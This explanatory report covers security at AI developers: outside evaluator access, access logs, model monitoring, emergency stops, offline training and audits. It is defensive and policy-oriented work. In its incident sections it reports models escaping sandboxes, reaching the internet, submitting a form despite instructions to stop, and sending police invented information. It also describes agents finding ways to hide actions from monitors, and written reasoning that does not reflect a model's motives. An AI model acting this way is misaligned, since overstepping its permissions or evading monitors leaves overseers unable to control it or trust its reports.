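They can then choose the least access that could answer the question. Giving the model problems to solve won't be enough in this case, because a model that hides an ability and a model that lacks it may give the same wrong answers. Fine-tuning the model on solved problems might bring out the hidden ability, so the evaluators need an interface for fine-tuning it, but not the weights file or the original training data. Before starting, both sides should say what they would conclude if the evaluators found nothing. If they could conclude little, the access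 is too limited.

To answer some questions, outside evaluators need documents and conversations more than access to the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks in 2025, it received an unredacted copy of the report, a draft internal critique of it, and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees.

The agreement should name each person who will have access, because approving an organisation could let in dozens of people whom nobody has checked. The developer should also examine how the evaluator protects information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to internally siloed, and limits on who can know what. Such precautions are necessary because attackers target evaluators too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models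 and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Evaluators who work with several developers might also accidentally carry secrets between them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that negotiators discussed having staff observe embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Such rules can quickly leave a small organisation short of staff. If each placement lasts four months and must be followed by a six-month break, the organisation needs 15 people to keep six places filled.

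Where evaluators work determines what they could take away. METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to a pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, where they found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that both researchers had company escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These restrictions make copying difficult, but an escort can see which files the evaluators find suspicious, and employees may speak less freely in front of one. The escort should therefore come from the security team and report only security problems. If the evaluators work elsewhere, the developer should check their sandbox, since Claude models have reached the open internet from supposedly sealed cyber tests.

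Access should end on a fixed date, but the schedule should leave time to test any fixes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a way around OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5, a jailbreak that took six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. A developer could reserve 20 business days for the first tests, suspend access while it fixes what the evaluators found, and then give them three more days to test the version it plans to release.

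The company and the evaluator should agree on publication rights before anyone knows the results. The tiers in the previous section help decide who should read what, but the contract must also specify who can demand a redaction, on what grounds and by when. According to Reuters, some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. "Confidential" could cover almost anything the evaluator learned, so a short list of protected subjects is better.

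Evaluators should also be free to say whether redactions affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR and Redwood had no such right in their pilot at OpenAI, so readers of the public summary can't tell how much is missing.

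When the work ends, the developer has to revoke the evaluators' access and confirm that it is gone. If six evaluators each have a login, a building pass, a laptop and two software keys, staff have 30 items to cancel or collect. If they handle each one correctly 98% of the time, there is a 45% chance that they miss at least one. Software keys are easy to forget because they can keep working after staff disable the person's login. In 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft, a chatbot supplier, to take large amounts of its customers' data from Salesforce.

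Setting evaluators' accounts to expire automatically removes most of the risk that they keep access after the evaluation ends. A second employee should then try the old credentials and check shared folders for leftover permissions. The evaluator should return its devices and confirm in writing that it has deleted its copies of restricted material. The developer can't fully verify the deletion, which is another reason to keep the material on its own systems from the start. The evaluators' duty of confidentiality also has to continue after their accounts expire.

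### What became of the September 2026 pledges

Evaluators have usually tested a model from outside the company, shortly before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding them inside AI companies and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Both companies then had to negotiate the details, and two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

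The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do good technical work, but a critical report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee.

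The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much closer to what Amodei promised. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Host and evaluator | Access | Control over the work and its publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people, with internal access roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
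| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: METR | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
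| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Tools for studying a model's internals during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Withholding the architecture seems reasonable, since its details are few enough to memorise and METR can judge many of the company's safety practices without them. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic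 grants METR employee-level access*.

METR's finances support its independence. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although developers provide access and computing credits. In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But it still depends on companies for access. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks, a comparison that favors Anthropic because regulators don't need a bank's permission to inspect it.

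OpenAI has not yet provided what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

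OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Starting with short pilots is reasonable, and some of the material is more sensitive than anything outside evaluators normally see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes a valuable right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

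The restrictions on conversations are harder to defend. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, but it also lets the company learn which employees have been talking to Apollo.

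In the weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. A written guarantee that staff may answer evaluators' questions within the agreed scope would probably help the pilots more than access to another database.

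### Who should decide when they disagree

In practice, the developer decides how much access evaluators get. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI chooses whether to grant it. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

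Developers have a reasonable claim to the final say over security. They know their systems best, and they suffer most of the commercial damage if a secret leaks. Evaluators have little reason to ask for less than everything they might find useful. But a developer can describe an embarrassing document as a security risk, and outsiders can't check the claim without reading the document. A developer that picks its own evaluators can also choose not to invite back any that ask for too much.

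Giving evaluators the final say would create the opposite problem, since a careless evaluator could demand the weights of every model it tested. Evaluators and developers should instead divide the decision. The evaluator should decide whether the access is enough to support a conclusion, because its name will be on the report. The developer should decide how to provide that access safely, for example by showing a document in a guarded room or running the evaluator's code on its own servers. If the developer refuses altogether, it should have to name the specific risk and explain why no safer method would work.

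Some disputes will remain, and someone without a stake in the release should settle them. A board committee can act quickly and already has access to the company's secrets, but its members are responsible for the company. A government body would be more independent. The EU code commits its signatories to give evaluators sufficient access but doesn't define what that means, so European officials could decide what counts as sufficient for those companies. They would need technical staff and a short deadline, since a ruling after the release would be of little use.

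Until someone rules on a developer's refusal to give access, the developer should not benefit from it. If evaluators can't test whether a model has a dangerous ability, the developer should apply the safeguards it would need if the model had it. A developer could still protect a secret for good security reasons, but would gain much less by refusing access just to avoid an inconvenient result.

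## Monitoring access and stopping a run

An approval record lists what people and models may do, and a log shows what they did. Comparing the two is the main way to catch someone who misuses legitimate access, because access restrictions don't block authorized users. The comparison has to happen quickly to stop a theft, since reviewing the log a month later can only show how it happened.

### What to record

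| Event | Record | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Requester, approver, exact permission, start and end | A permission that no request explains |
| Session | Person, device, model version, number of requests | 4,000 questions under an approval for 300 |
| Copy | File, size, destination, the person or program responsible | A checkpoint in storage that the run doesn't use |
| Export | The same, plus the approvers and the recipient | A transfer that starts before the second approval |
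| Tool use by a model | Job, model version, assigned task, each command and its result | A search for passwords during a maths task |
| Network request by a model | Job, destination, amount of data, whether the network blocked it | An outside destination during an offline run |

Copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged, so the access log may hold the only evidence of a theft. The log should also include blocked attempts. One blocked request is probably a bug, but 200 in an hour suggest that a person or a model is looking for a way around the controls.

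The log shouldn't become another store of dangerous answers. For tests on a reduced-refusal model, the log can record a reference number for each answer while the answer itself stays in the restricted store. Investigators who need the text can request access like anyone else.

Neither operators nor models should be able to edit the log or switch it off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness METR and Redwood found at OpenAI could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A developer can reduce this risk by sending each entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but refuses deletions. It should also investigate when entries stop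 unexpectedly, for example when a job that normally produces 1,000 an hour suddenly produces none.

### Who reads the logs

Software has to read most of the session records. AINews describes an earlier OpenAI system that used GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of sessions in which AI agents wrote code inside the company. It flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes, caught every incident staff had reported, and found others they had missed. At five minutes per session, reading 20 million sessions would take more than 900 people a year.

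Less than 0.1% of agent activity fell outside the monitoring system, but 0.1% of 20 million sessions is still 20,000. The gaps were mainly in custom or local setups, where someone trying to avoid monitoring would probably choose to work.

People then review the log entries the software flags. A reviewer from outside the run's team may not know whether copying a checkpoint at 3 a.m. is theft or a normal recovery from a disk failure. The reviewer can ask a project engineer other than whoever made the copy, and should check the answer against the record of disk faults.

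### Why most alerts are false

Suppose staff hold 10,000 sessions a week with restricted models, and the monitoring software wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That produces 10 false alerts a week, or 520 a year. Suppose also that one session a year involves real misuse, and the software has an 80% chance of detecting it. That adds an expected 0.8 real alerts a year, so only about one alert in 650 is real, even though the software correctly clears 99.9% of innocent sessions.

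These rates are invented, and 80% is probably optimistic for an insider who knows what the software looks for. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Mika Aalto, head of the security company Hoxhunt, who compares finding insiders to looking for "needles in boxes of needles", because the people being monitored are authorised users doing their jobs.

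If each alert takes two hours to investigate, ten alerts a week take 20 hours, less than one person's working week. But a theft can happen at any hour, and keeping one investigator on duty at all times takes about five people, as with the storage engineers in the earlier example of a personnel cap. The size of the team therefore depends more on the need for constant cover than on the number of alerts. The five can do other security work between alerts, and a small developer could instead have staff on call at home.

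Boredom is a bigger problem than workload. A real alert arrives about once every 15 months, so each of the five investigators would handle one roughly every six years. After hundreds of false alarms, many people would start closing alerts without investigating them properly. Planting an occasional fake theft would give the investigators something to find.

The developer can also put a second automatic check between the software and the investigators. If this check passes 90% of real alerts but only 5% of false ones, the investigators receive about 27 alerts a year, and one in 37 is real. The overall chance of detecting the misuse falls from 80% to 72%. This is probably worthwhile if the investigators use the time saved to examine each remaining alert thoroughly.

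Narrower permissions also help. If the developer cuts sessions to 1,000 a week by removing unneeded access, false alerts fall to 52 a year. About one alert in 66 would then be real if the same misuse occurred.

### When an alert should stop a run

If every alert stopped a large run, 520 false alarms a year would cost $104 million, at the $200,000 per false alarm assumed earlier. Most alerts should therefore lead to a cheaper response, such as suspending one person's session or holding an export until an investigator has checked it.

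A few events justify stopping the run immediately, because waiting could allow harm that nobody can undo:

- Weights are leaving through a route that nobody approved.
- A model in an offline run has reached the internet.
- Someone has changed the training code or data without the required approval.
- The monitoring has failed, and nobody has restored it within a short fixed time, such as ten minutes.

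The first response to an alert should preserve evidence. If an engineer wipes the machine, investigators may never learn whether anyone took a copy off-site.

The stop must also work when the job's own software is faulty or hostile. OpenAI's Control Room, which blocks model output to unauthorised jobs, is designed for this. Raj reports that OpenAI put the stop in the system that runs the models, not in the researchers' own code, because that code is scattered across many projects and changes often. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room, which then denies the job's later requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent authorisations to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

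Cutting off a model's output doesn't necessarily stop programs the model has already started, and it doesn't prevent an engineer from downloading a checkpoint. A complete stop should therefore also close the sandbox, cut the job's network connections and suspend the logins involved.

A US bill that Representative Ted Lieu wanted to pass in 2026 would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article on his office's website. A procedure that took two days could satisfy that requirement, so a useful law would also set a maximum time.

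### OpenAI's August 2026 rules

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI published the most specific timetable any developer has given for responding to a model's behaviour. The company had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools.

The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they have covered every use with tools since 7 August, when OpenAI decided it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities. In November, OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

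The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. As with the second check in the example above, the small detectors can raise many false alarms if a better one reviews their alerts.

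OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Requiring proof of a false alarm is a good rule because doubt then leads to a pause instead of more discussion. But the two periods add up to an hour. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that time, compared with seven during Control Room's 35-second delay. An hour would be fast enough to interrupt the 56-hour theft in the earlier egress-limit example, but far too slow to stop a model from sending out a short secret or attacking an outside website. Those cases need an automatic response. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has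 since arranged for work to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. If that output costs $100 million a year, monitoring adds about $20 million. A company under financial pressure will be tempted to monitor only a sample of sessions. Monitoring half would save up to half the monitoring cost, but a rare and serious action would have a 50% chance of being missed.

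The monitors also depend partly on models describing their intentions truthfully. Research from Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual motives or goals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning. Outsiders can't yet judge how well that works. A network request is better evidence than the model's explanation of it, so monitors shouldn't clear a suspicious action just because the model gave a sensible reason.

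### Treating a model as a holder of access

OpenAI names two ways that models with Astra's cyber abilities could lead to severe harm. A malicious person could use the model, or the model could take unauthorised actions without a malicious user. To guard against the second, a developer has to grant permissions to models much as it does to staff.

Each job a model runs should have its own account, as with other software, so that the log separates the model's actions from the engineer's. The account should name a person responsible for the job, expire when the job ends, and have fewer permissions than that person. An engineer may be able to read 40 code repositories, but a model fixing one test probably needs only one.

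Companies often do the opposite. In SecureWorld's article, Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust says that organisations give autonomous agents broad and often persistent permissions, so the agents can expose data or act beyond their purpose without any human intending it. Official guidance has also been slow to address this risk. In 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency updated its guide to insider threats for the first time in six years. The new material on AI covers people who use AI to deceive employees, but not AI systems that misuse their own access.

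Unlike an employee, a model can run as 1,000 copies at once, so a limit of 20 outside requests per hour for each copy would allow 20,000 per hour in total. The developer should limit requests for the whole job as well as for each copy. It should also control which copies may communicate, since two copies could together do something that neither has permission to do alone. OpenAI now lets agents in training communicate only with authorisation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

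Suspending a model's access is easier than suspending a person's. It involves no employment law, and a false alarm doesn't damage the model's reputation. A developer can therefore set a lower threshold for interrupting a model than for locking out an engineer, as long as the interruptions aren't so frequent that staff look for ways around the monitor.

### The incidents of July to October 2026

In July, models in an OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Business Standard reports that the models lacked their usual safeguards because OpenAI had intended them to stay inside the test. OpenAI later redesigned its networks so that a single compromise wouldn't give a model unauthorised internet access, which suggests that the original setup lacked a second, independent barrier.

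In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI says that retrospective tests indicate its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This is the company's assessment of its own safeguards, but if it is right, customers were using models under stronger safeguards than OpenAI's own staff applied to a more dangerous test.

Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused riskier research uses of its frontier models. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run when it published the August rules.

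Anthropic disclosed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models on 30 July and 9 September. Some Claude models had reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be isolated, and nobody had checked that the isolation was in place before the tests started. Google has also reported misbehaving models, according to Engadget.

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. The environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the network didn't fully enforce that rule. A Reuters report by Singh dates the incident to 2 September, which is almost certainly a mistake. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) gives 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October.

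During the pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It used teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment, closed the ones they found, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut down jobs. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, with no live internet access during frontier training, and announced the new arrangement on 23 October.

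Anthropic had meanwhile reviewed its models' use of the web in other kinds of work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company published the results on 9 October. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which the system flagged as spam. Other models took unauthorised actions on live websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than those it had disclosed earlier.

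In the form case, the developer relied on an instruction when it should have restricted the model's permissions. A model that only has to fill in a form can work on a copy of the page that can't send anything. More generally, permission to read a website shouldn't include permission to submit data to it. Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It also tested new automatic blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped every one. This result is encouraging but expected, since the company already knew what those cases looked like.

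The total number of incidents is uncertain. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents showed a loss of control. The two figures don't conflict, because one incident can affect several organisations and the state may define an incident differently.

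### The dispute over training without the internet

OpenAI argues for offline training because it considers none of alignment research, monitoring or the security of the internet's infrastructure currently good enough to justify live access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Research clusters run models before and during that training, whereas customers normally get them afterward.

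Models in training can still use browsers, other computer tools and code environments. Instead of live websites, they see what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages. OpenAI says that training and most evaluations don't need the live internet. If so, the rule of least access supports removing live access, however good the monitoring is.

An offline rule also makes monitoring easier. If a model may visit any website, software has to pick out a few harmful visits from thousands of legitimate ones. Under an offline rule, any successful outside connection is a violation, so the false-alarm rate should be far lower than in the example of 10,000 sessions. A lower rate makes it practical for the developer to stop the run automatically.

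The isolation isn't complete, however. Constantin reports that tests still need some outside links to run and to let staff watch them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard, nearly all of these remaining services had flaws through which OpenAI's testing agents later got some internet access. Monitoring therefore weakens the isolation somewhat. One remedy is to keep the logs inside the restricted network and have reviewers read them there, though this makes it harder to respond remotely.

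Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them, in Iowa or wherever the centres are. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) reports his view that this would be a huge burden, and that the security benefit might not justify it if one company acted alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building and changing the environments.

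Adler's objection applies mainly to a stricter arrangement than the one OpenAI adopted, because OpenAI kept some links. The engineer's point is stronger. If 2,000 researchers each change an environment once a week, and one change in 10,000 accidentally opens a path to the internet, the company gets about ten new openings a year. An inspection before a run starts won't find an opening created in the run's third week, so software has to test the boundary continuously. OpenAI says it uses its own models for this.

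Those tests provide the best evidence for the new arrangement, but they also show its limits. OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens on them. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors. That is a much weaker claim than saying no route exists, and the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

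Some repairs also depend on people outside the company. The agents helped reveal a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's maintainers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security problem, but didn't release a new version at the time. A developer that had installed every official update would still have had the flaw.

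The effect on the models is unknown. Infocom notes that cached pages and simulations may not train models as well as free access to the internet would. Cached pages also become outdated, and a simulated shop can't react to an order exactly as a real one does. A model trained this way may first encounter the live web during internal deployment, when it also gets much wider access to company systems. Offline training would then have postponed part of the risk, which is still an improvement if the model has completed its safety training by then. The first weeks of internal use nonetheless deserve close monitoring.

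OpenAI says it will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it does not say what those safeguards would have to achieve. It should set that standard now, for the same reason it should set capability thresholds before seeing a model's score. A researcher who wants live access for a particular run can always argue that the safeguards have improved.

### Staff privacy and leaks in conversation

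False alarms exhaust investigators and also put innocent employees under suspicion. If 520 false alerts a year are spread randomly among 1,000 staff, about 40% of the staff will face at least one. An investigator should therefore begin with a private question, such as "What were you copying on Tuesday?", and the alert should stay out of the employee's personnel file unless it proves to be real.

Investigators can usually start without knowing whom they are investigating. The software can replace each name with a code, and two people must agree to reveal the name if the activity still looks suspicious. The developer should tell staff what it records and how long it keeps the records. It should not monitor personal devices or accounts unless the employee uses them for restricted work. Legal limits on monitoring staff differ between countries, so a developer with offices in several countries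 may need more than one version of the policy.

Security specialists disagree about how much monitoring helps. In SecureWorld's article, Aviv Nahum of Above Security criticises companies that reconstruct events only after someone raises a concern, and wants them to continuously understand how people behave. Aalto argues that "fear-based monitoring" and infrequent compliance training have failed to change behaviour, and prefers to coach people at the moment they make a mistake. An AI developer can reasonably apply Nahum's approach to the few systems that hold weights, reduced-refusal models and dangerous answers, and Aalto's to everything else. For example, a researcher about to paste a restricted document into a public chatbot needs an on-screen warning much more than an investigation a week later.

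Access logs can also expose whistleblowers. If a newspaper reports that a run continued after crossing its danger threshold, the company can use the log of who opened the safety report to look for the source. The policy should forbid managers from searching the logs to find out who spoke to a regulator or an outside evaluator. It should require someone outside management, such as a board member, to approve any search connected with a public disclosure. Otherwise, staff may avoid opening safety reports.

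Access logs can't detect an employee describing a method to a friend from memory, because the employee doesn't have to open a file, and reading the file earlier was a normal part of their job.

Recording conversations at work wouldn't solve the problem of leaks. If 1,000 employees each have 50 conversations a week and software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, investigators would get 2,600 false alerts a year. Anyone planning a leak would wait until they had left the building. Staff would also become less willing to discuss problems, including safety problems.

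Logs can still help after such a leak. If a rival appears to know a method, the log shows who had read about it. An investigator can talk to ten people within a week, but a list of 500 is of little use. The log can also reveal preparation, such as a researcher opening 60 unfamiliar documents in the month before resigning. To learn about the conversation itself, a developer has to rely on employees. They will often notice when a stranger at a conference questions them too closely about their work, and are more likely to report it if the company thanks them than if it searches their laptops.

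## Checking that the controls work

Suppose a developer's policy says that staff lose their access on the day they leave. To find out whether an engineer who left last Tuesday can still log in, a reviewer, who may be an employee, a hired auditor or a government inspector, has to try the login. A copy of the policy proves only that the rule exists, and a demonstration of the software that disables accounts proves only that the software was built.

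### What to ask for

| Ask for | What it proves | How to find out whether the control works |
|---|---|---|
| The current access list, next to the payroll | Which accounts have permission, and which belong to people who have left | Trace every unmatched account to a contract or a program |
| A random sample of approvals with their reasons | Someone recorded a decision | Compare each approval with the log of what the person then did |
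| The time taken to revoke each leaver's access | How fast the company says it acts | Try old logins, building passes and software keys |
| The record of exceptions | Which departures from the rules the company knows about | Search the logs for departures missing from the record |
| A rehearsed stop | The stop worked once, under those conditions | Repeat it without warning, at night and on different kinds of job |
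| An authorised attempt to break the rules | Whether this tester got through in the time allowed | Fix what the tester found, then have someone else try |

The reviewer should watch an administrator extract the access list from the system, because a spreadsheet prepared for the review may be incomplete. Suppose the list has 63 accounts. The reviewer matches 55 to people on the payroll, four to contracts with outside staff, and two to programs. The remaining two belong to people who left in the spring, so the process for removing access when people leave has failed at least twice.

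Checking a sample of approvals can reveal bad approvals but not permissions that nobody approved, since those have no approval record. The reviewer should therefore also sample the permissions now in force and look for each one's approval record.

A median can hide the worst delays in revoking access. If 40 people left last year and the company revoked access within an hour for 38 of them but took 30 days for the other two, the median is under an hour. The reviewer should ask for the slowest cases and whether anyone used those accounts after their owners left.

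An empty record of exceptions at a company of any size probably means that staff don't write exceptions down. Emergency access is the easiest kind of exception to check, because each use should appear in both the access log and the record.

During a rehearsed stop, the reviewer should time how long it takes to end the model's output, the programs it started, its network connections and the logins involved. OpenAI's 35-second figure for its Control Room service covers only the model's output. Interrupting a small job loses less work, but the company should also stop a large one occasionally, perhaps just after it has saved a checkpoint.

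An authorised attempt to get past the controls needs written permission, a list of systems the tester must leave alone, and someone who can call it off. The tester can try to extract a file of random numbers that is as large as the real weights and sits in the same storage, so that a successful test doesn't leak the weights. The investigators who handle alerts shouldn't know the date of the test. At least one test should start from an ordinary employee's account, because a test from outside gives little evidence of what an insider could do.

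If a tester fails to get past the controls, the strength of the evidence this provides depends on who the tester was and how long they had. One capable person working for two weeks is comparable to RAND's OC2 attacker. Their failure is weak evidence that the controls would stop an OC4 attacker with 100 specialists and a year.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer picks 60 grants of access at random and finds no faults. If a fraction *p* of all grants were faulty, the chance of a clean sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest fault rate that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

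*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 grants, *p* is 4.9%, and for 300 it is 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answers. Reaching 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean grants, which few reviewers have time to read.

If the company made 12,000 grants in the year, finding no faults in a sample of 60 is compatible with more than 500 faulty grants overall, and finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with about 120. A single fault among the 60 would raise the upper limit on the fault rate from 4.9% to just under 8%. The reviewer should then find out what went wrong, because an approver who misread a date is a much smaller problem than one who approved a friend's request.

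The formula works only if the reviewer chooses the grants at random from a complete list. If a manager chooses them, a clean sample is almost no evidence that the other grants are sound. The reviewer should also decide beforehand what counts as a fault, such as a reason too vague to check, an approver on the project's own team, or access that outlasted the task.

Random samples are good at finding common carelessness but are likely to miss a single theft. If one grant out of 12,000 let someone steal a checkpoint, a sample of 300 would have a 2.5% chance of including it. The reviewer should therefore check every export of weights and every use of emergency access, and sample only the routine grants.

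By the same formula, one successful rehearsal of a stop is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, and 12 successes in a row are compatible with a rate of up to 22%. Rehearsals are still worth doing because the first few often reveal an obvious problem, such as an on-call number that nobody answers. But a company also needs engineers who can explain why the stop should work when the job's own software is faulty.

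### Why clean records can't rule out a leak

A reviewer who samples records can learn only about the full set of records the sample was drawn from. A conversation over dinner creates no record, so even reading the full set wouldn't reveal a leak there.

Suppose 50 people have properly approved access to a method, and each has the 0.1% yearly chance of leaking it assumed earlier. The chance that at least one leaks it in a year is 4.9%. An audit that finds all 50 approvals in order doesn't change that figure, because the company meant to give these people access. The audit helps only by showing that the number of people with access is 50 rather than, for example, 500.

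A developer can look for leaks, for instance by watching for fingerprinted copies of its documents outside the company. Finding one would prove a leak, but the absence of copies is only weak evidence that the method is still secret, since a rival who obtained it would have every reason to use it quietly. A reviewer can honestly report how many people have ever had access and whether the company has found a leak, but the summary for the board should not say that there was no leak just because none was found.

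### The Google trade-secret case

The most detailed court record of an insider theft at an AI developer concerns Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had guards, cameras, badge readers and two-factor logins. It also logged file transfers and used both software and analysts to look for suspicious activity. It limited access to the trade secrets in the case to employees whose jobs related to them. A reviewer who checked only whether these controls existed would probably have been satisfied.

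Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres, so he had legitimate access. The indictment alleges that between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential material into a note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. More than 1,000 files left Google this way.

Google detected a later batch of uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy. Google suspended his network access about three weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his earlier activity and found the 1,000 files, about 19 months after the first upload.

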